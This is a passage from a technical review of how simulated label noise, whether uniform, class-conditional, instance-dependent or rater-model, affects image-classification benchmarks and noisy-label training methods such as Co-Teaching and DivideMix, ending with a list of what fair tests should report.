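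Two sets of labels can differ only where at least one is wrong, so the distance between them cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The distance between the high-noise raters' labels and the original CIFAR-10H labels could be at most 0.524 + 0.048 = 0.572, but the reported distance is 0.742, which confirms the mismatch. The CILN distances are all within their limits. For low contrast, for example, the limit is 0.521 and the reported distance is 0.486.

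The distance also cannot be smaller than the difference between the two error rates. The three pools of raters would therefore have distances of 0.08 to 0.18, 0.17 to 0.27 and 0.48 to 0.57 from the original human labels. The values for CILN in the table fall inside these ranges, so we cannot tell from the published figures which benchmark is closer to people.

When the distance is measured against labels with few errors, it mainly reflects how many errors the simulation makes. Glass blur gives 64.6% wrong labels and a distance of 0.653. Mild frost, leaving out images the models had already mislabelled, gives 2.8% wrong labels and a distance of 0.051, close to the 0.048 that error-free labels would get. Islam and colleagues find that mild weather effects and mild digital damage are the most human-like settings, as we would expect if fewer errors lower the distance.

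They also warn that CIFAR-10H does not show how people would label badly degraded images, because the workers saw the originals. A direct test would be to have people label the same blurred or frosted photographs and compare their errors with the models' errors.

### How much errors vary within a class

A second measure, the noise transition heterogeneity of Islam and colleagues, compares the label distribution p_i of each case with the average m_i for its true class. For N cases, the formula is:

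H = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p_i(k) − m_i(k))²

H is 0 under class-conditional noise. If a fifth of the images in each class are blurred, the X-ray annotator's average error rate is 12%, so a clear image contributes 2 × 0.07² = 0.010 and a blurred one 2 × 0.28² = 0.157. The average of these, weighted by the shares of clear and blurred images, is H = 0.039. If annotators always mislabelled the same 12% of images and never any others, H would be 0.211, the maximum for two classes at this error rate.

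The rater models score 0.088, 0.121 and 0.152 at low, medium and high noise. CILN settings with similar noise rates score 0.070 to 0.081, 0.115 to 0.135, and 0.140 to 0.171. The two benchmarks therefore have about the same degree of instance dependence. The measure does not show whether the errors fall on the cases people find hard. A simulation that mislabelled only the easiest photographs could score as high as one that mislabelled only the hardest.

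The effect of feature-dependent noise also depends on how the noise varies with the features. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) compared several kinds on artificial data. One had the same effect on accuracy as class-conditional noise, within statistical error. Another, designed as the worst case, lowered accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%. According to the paper, the important question is whether the probability of a correct label changes with the features. The random projection method, in which the features affect only the choice of wrong label, may therefore be a weak test of feature-dependent noise.

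### The small-loss rule

Many methods for noisy labels try to find the wrong labels and ignore them. They usually rely on the small-loss rule, which treats examples that are easy to fit as correctly labelled. The loss of an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives its label. If a network gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat and a 2% probability of showing a truck, the label "cat" has a loss of 0.1 and "truck" a loss of 3.9.

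The rule depends on the order in which networks learn. They tend to fit correct labels in the first passes through the data, called epochs, and memorise wrong ones later. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, turned this into a training method:

1. Create two networks with the same design but different random starting weights.
2. For each batch of 128 examples, let each network pick the examples with the smallest losses.
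3. Train each network on the examples that the other one picked.
4. Reduce the share of examples picked over the first ten epochs, from nearly all of them to 1 minus the noise rate.

The method uses two networks because a network that trains on its own selection reinforces its own mistakes. The schedule lets the networks learn from almost all the examples at first, then drop suspect ones before memorising them. The method requires the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume is known, though they add that it can be estimated from a validation set.

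The Co-Teaching paper tested its method on uniform noise and on noise that mislabels some images in each class as one other class. On handwritten digits with 50% uniform noise, Co-Teaching reached 91.3% accuracy, against 66.1% for plain training. Neither kind of noise depends on the individual image.

DivideMix, a later method, fits two bell curves to the losses of all the training examples. It keeps the labels of the low-loss group, discards the labels of the other group, and uses that group's images as unlabelled training data. It does not need to be given the noise rate, but it still assumes that wrong labels have higher losses.

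The assumption that wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones is weakest for the mistakes people make most often. Suppose a cat looks so much like a dog that a well-trained network gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 55%. The wrong label "dog" then has a loss of 0.6 and the correct label a loss of 0.9, so a rule that selects low-loss labels ranks the wrong label above the correct one. Chong and colleagues found that the losses of human errors in their tweet data overlapped heavily with those of correct labels, while the losses of uniform and class-conditional errors were distinctly high.

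The timing of sample selection also matters. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains that a network trained for too few epochs before selection starts has not yet learned the correct labels, while one trained for too many has begun to fit the wrong ones. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured how well the loss separates correctly labelled from mislabelled examples in CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. At one threshold, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.49 after 10 epochs to 0.29 after 60.

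Rare classes cause another kind of failure. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, one of them much more common than the others. Correct labels in the rare classes often had higher losses than wrong labels because the network had seen few examples. For two of these classes, Co-Teaching discarded every correct label early in training and ended with 0% accuracy on them. At 20% noise, overall accuracy was 73.1% for Co-Teaching and 66.7% for DivideMix, against 80.0% for plain training. At 50% noise, both methods beat plain training by at least ten points.

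### Harder for two classes, easier for many

Gu and colleagues compared five training methods on labels from rater models and on labels with uniform noise at the same error rate. They used four image datasets at three noise levels each. The table shows results for plain training and Co-Teaching at the medium noise level. The first two datasets have two classes.

| Dataset and noise rate | Plain, rater models | Plain, uniform | Co-Teaching, rater models | Co-Teaching, uniform |
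|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue images, 18% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Cats and dogs, 20% | 85.4% | 88.8% | 89.7% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 19% | 78.4% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 38% | 51.1% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 44.6% |

With two classes, most methods did worse on the rater models' labels than on labels with uniform noise. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, they did better on the rater models' labels, and on CIFAR-10 the results were mixed. Gu and colleagues explain that with two classes, the models' errors fall near the boundary between them, where correct labels matter most for training a classifier. With many classes, a model usually confuses similar ones, such as two mammals, so a wrong label is still partly informative, whereas under uniform noise a mammal may be labelled a vehicle.

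The type of label noise most consistently affected how much the special methods helped. Co-Teaching's advantage over plain training was smaller with the rater models than with uniform noise in all six CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 at the medium level, it was 13.3 points with uniform noise but only 3.2 with the rater models. In the two-class tasks, the advantage did not change in a consistent direction.

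The ranking changed less clearly. In six of the twelve comparisons, the same method was the most accurate of the five under both kinds of noise. In five of the other six, the winner led by about a point or less, which is within the usual variation between training runs. These results give good reason to doubt the size of the gains reported with uniform noise, but only weak reason to doubt which method comes first.

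Gu and colleagues also left some results out of the comparison. Two further methods did not significantly improve results on their data, and none of the methods clearly beat plain training on the large ImageNet dataset. Readers who saw only the published comparison could overestimate how often such methods help.

The damage from the rater models' errors also depended on the task and on pretraining. Noise did more harm when one class was much more common than the other. It did less harm to networks pretrained on ImageNet, except on the tissue images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. Accuracy also fell faster with noise on easy tasks, such as cats and dogs (97.8% with clean labels), than on hard ones, such as the tissue images (87.7%).

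Simulated raters also let researchers test methods that use information about who gave each label. Such information would be useless under uniform noise with one error rate for everyone. Gu and colleagues trained a model to correct labels using facts about the rater, such as its accuracy and amount of training, together with true labels for 10% of the images. On CIFAR-10 at the high noise level, this raised accuracy to 73.4%, from 62.4% for plain training with the same true labels.

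### Two realistic benchmarks that disagree

Algan and Ulusoy (2020), in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, generated instance-dependent noise differently. They trained a network, used its softened predictions to train a second network of the same size, and changed the labels of images that were similar to another class according to the second network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 35% wrong labels.

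| Noise | Plain training | Forward correction | D2L | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 52% | 59% | 59% | 57% |
| Class-conditional | 52% | 54% | 54% | 57% |
| Feature-dependent | 38% | 41% | 28% | 55% |
| Concentrated in clusters | 31% | 35% | 26% | 57% |

Here the ranking did change. D2L, which monitors training for signs that the network has started to fit noise, tied for first under uniform noise but came last under feature-dependent noise, ten points below plain training. Co-Teaching's results hardly changed.

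Algan and Ulusoy's results for plain training contradict those of Gu and colleagues. On the same dataset at a similar noise rate, plain training scored 14 points lower with feature-dependent errors than with uniform noise, but 17 points higher with errors from rater models. A likely reason is that Algan and Ulusoy changed the labels of the most ambiguous images systematically, which moves the boundary between classes, whereas a pool of raters who disagree leaves many ambiguous images with correct labels. Both kinds of noise are instance-dependent, but they support opposite conclusions about whether such noise is harder to learn from than uniform noise.

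The rater models do not obviously reproduce what makes human errors harmful. On CIFAR-10 at about 19% noise, plain training did 5.5 points better with the rater models than with uniform noise. At a similar rate, it did about five points worse on the human labels of CIFAR-10N than on synthetic labels. The two baselines differ, though, because the synthetic labels for CIFAR-10N had the same pattern of confusion between classes as the human labels.

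Ma and colleagues looked for the best of ten methods on seven medical datasets. The highest average accuracy went to different methods under each kind of noise:

| Noise | Methods with the highest average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Co-Teaching+ and DivideMix |
| Synthetic instance-dependent | Co-Teaching and CoDis |
| Real annotation errors | SCE and CDR |

CoDis is a variant of Co-Teaching. SCE and CDR keep all the training examples. SCE changes the loss function to tolerate wrong labels, and CDR restricts the parameters that tend to memorise noise. A hospital that chose its method from the synthetic instance-dependent results would not have chosen SCE or CDR.

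This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the errors, because the datasets with real errors also contain different images and very uneven classes. The synthetic noise was also only partly instance-dependent, because a network chose a plausible wrong label for each image but the program drew the chance of an error at random, regardless of the image. Rankings were equally unstable with the simulated judges of robot behaviour, where margin noise was very damaging on one simulated body and indistinguishable from uniform noise on others.

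### When one wrong label dominates

Islam and colleagues compared plain training, Co-Teaching and DivideMix on CILN and on the rater models' labels. The networks trained on the original photographs, paired with labels that models had given to degraded versions of them. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs.

| Source of labels | Wrong labels | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
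|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater models, low noise | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| CILN, frost (1) | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Rater models, medium noise | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| CILN, snow (3) | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Rater models, high noise | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, low contrast (5) | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| CILN, random pixel noise (3) | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
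| CILN, glass blur (3) | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

At noise rates near 10% and 20%, the two benchmarks rank the three methods in the same order and give similar accuracies. Near 48%, Co-Teaching beats plain training by 2.5 points with the rater models but trails it by about 16 points on the two closest CILN settings. Plain training loses only three or four points between the benchmarks.

Islam and colleagues attribute the collapse to attractors, classes whose labels are wrongly given to images from many other classes. Under low contrast, about 29% of the images are labelled "cat", and three quarters of those labels are wrong. A network quickly learns to predict "cat" often, so these wrong labels have small losses. At this noise rate, Co-Teaching keeps about 53% of the examples. If it kept every image labelled "cat", those images would make up more than half of its training data.

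The researchers also suggest that wrong labels become easy to fit because they match the degraded image. This can be only part of the cause, because with random pixel noise Co-Teaching did almost equally badly on the original photographs (44.9%) and the degraded ones (44.7%). Under low contrast, its accuracy did fall, from 42.8% on the originals to 22.1% on the degraded images. The collapse also remained after the researchers removed images that a model had mislabelled before the degradation, so ordinary ambiguity does not explain it.

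The Co-Teaching result looks technically sound, because two groups' figures differ by at most 2.4 percentage points. On the rater models' labels, Islam and colleagues obtained 85.6%, 82.3% and 65.8% at three noise levels, and Gu and colleagues had reported 85.9%, 81.6% and 63.4% at the same levels.

The DivideMix result is much weaker evidence. DivideMix trailed plain training by 15 points even with 11% noise, where there was little to correct. In the CIFAR-10N comparison, its accuracy stayed above 92% on labels that were 40% wrong. The settings in the CILN study probably did not suit it, so its further decline at high noise is little evidence of how it responds to attractors.

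It is also unclear how often people produce such attractors. The experiment shows that the small-loss rule can fail badly when errors converge on one class, but not that it fails on the labels annotators usually produce, which contain fewer errors and spread them more widely.

### Objections to model-made benchmarks

Chong and colleagues attribute to Algan and Ulusoy the concern that feature-dependent noise may favour models similar to those that generated it. The clearest example is the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which uses a network's own predictions as the true labels, making that network the best possible classifier for the task. A learner of the same design can in principle match it exactly, but one of a different design may not.

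The bias can also run the other way, because one network's errors may be easy for a similar network to memorise, which would make the similar network look worse. Gu and colleagues used a ResNet50, a common image network, as the learner for all five training methods. Their pools of raters for CIFAR-10 included no ResNet50 at low noise, one at medium noise and two at high noise.

This bias affects comparisons of methods that use the same network less than comparisons of different networks, but it does not disappear, because a method that relies on the small-loss rule is more vulnerable to errors that are easy to fit. Algan and Ulusoy repeated their experiments on small pictures of clothing with a simpler network, got consistent results and called them "model-agnostic". This is reassuring, but it covers only one alternative design. A stronger check would leave one family of networks out of the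 pool and test whether the conclusions also hold for a learner from that family.

Results also depend on which raters are in the pool. Other voters might produce other attractors, and Co-Teaching's collapse depends on attractors. Human labels have the same problem. In CIFAR-10H, 4.8% of the labels are wrong. When Herde and colleagues kept only the labels of its 100 least accurate workers, 22.5% were wrong, and the share was higher still with only the worst 40, 20 or 10. Every method lost accuracy as the pool got worse, but their own method mostly stayed ahead. Varying the pool shows which conclusions depend on it, and this is much easier to do in a simulation than by recruiting new people.

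Uniform noise is easier to generate than instance-dependent noise. A program can apply it to any dataset in seconds and hit the noise rate exactly, while Gu and colleagues had to train 10 to 20 networks for each pool and set aside half the training data. Instance-dependent noise can be just as reproducible, however, because researchers can publish the labels once for everyone to use, as Gu and colleagues, Islam and colleagues, and Algan and Ulusoy all did. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* fixes one file of wrong labels for each combination of dataset, noise type, noise rate and random seed, and trains every method on the same file.

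Uniform noise is still useful as a first check. The best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on the true ones, so if a method fails this check, the labels are not the cause. Recent papers mostly use it as one test among several. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* both also use class-conditional noise, instance-dependent noise and human labels.

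### What a fair test should report

Accuracy can depend as much on when researchers measure it as on the type of noise. Ma and colleagues report it in three ways. The first uses the epoch with the highest accuracy on the clean test data, though nobody could identify that epoch in practice. The second uses the epoch that does best on a noisy validation set, and the third averages the final five epochs. The table shows their results for nine types of tissue with 50% noise.

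| Accuracy measured at | Plain, uniform | Plain, instance-dependent | Co-Teaching, uniform | Co-Teaching, instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best epoch on test data | 93.8% | 76.6% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| Best epoch on noisy validation data | 93.0% | 76.3% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Final five epochs | 52.3% | 56.5% | 82.8% | 86.5% |

At the best epoch, instance-dependent noise is 17 points harder than uniform noise for plain training, and Co-Teaching helps only with the instance-dependent kind. Over the final epochs, instance-dependent noise is slightly easier, and Co-Teaching gains 30 points under both. A paper that reported only one of these rows could support either side of the argument, depending on the row.

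Noisy validation data can mislead as well. Algan and Ulusoy corrupted 35% of the labels in the clothing pictures, including those in the validation set. With uniform noise, the network scored 58% on the validation set and 89% on clean test images. With feature-dependent noise, it scored 83% on the validation set but only 76% on the test images. The validation scores alone would make the more harmful noise look milder. Increasing the training set tenfold raised test accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise but left it at 76% to 77% under feature-dependent noise.

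A test of whether realistic errors change the conclusions would therefore need to report:

- the same images and the same noise rate under uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent errors, with the class-conditional labels drawn from the transition matrix of the instance-dependent ones, so that only the placement of errors within classes differs
- results on human labels of the same images, where they exist, to show which synthetic noise predicts them best
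- plain training with the same network and the same amount of computation, and each method's gain over it, including methods that brought none
- accuracy at the end of training and at the epoch chosen on noisy validation data, with the spread over several runs
- accuracy for each class when some classes are rare
- whether a method received the true noise rate, as Co-Teaching does in its original tests
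- the models that generated the errors, and results for at least one learner of a different design
- the distance to human labels at a matched noise rate, next to the distance that error-free labels would score
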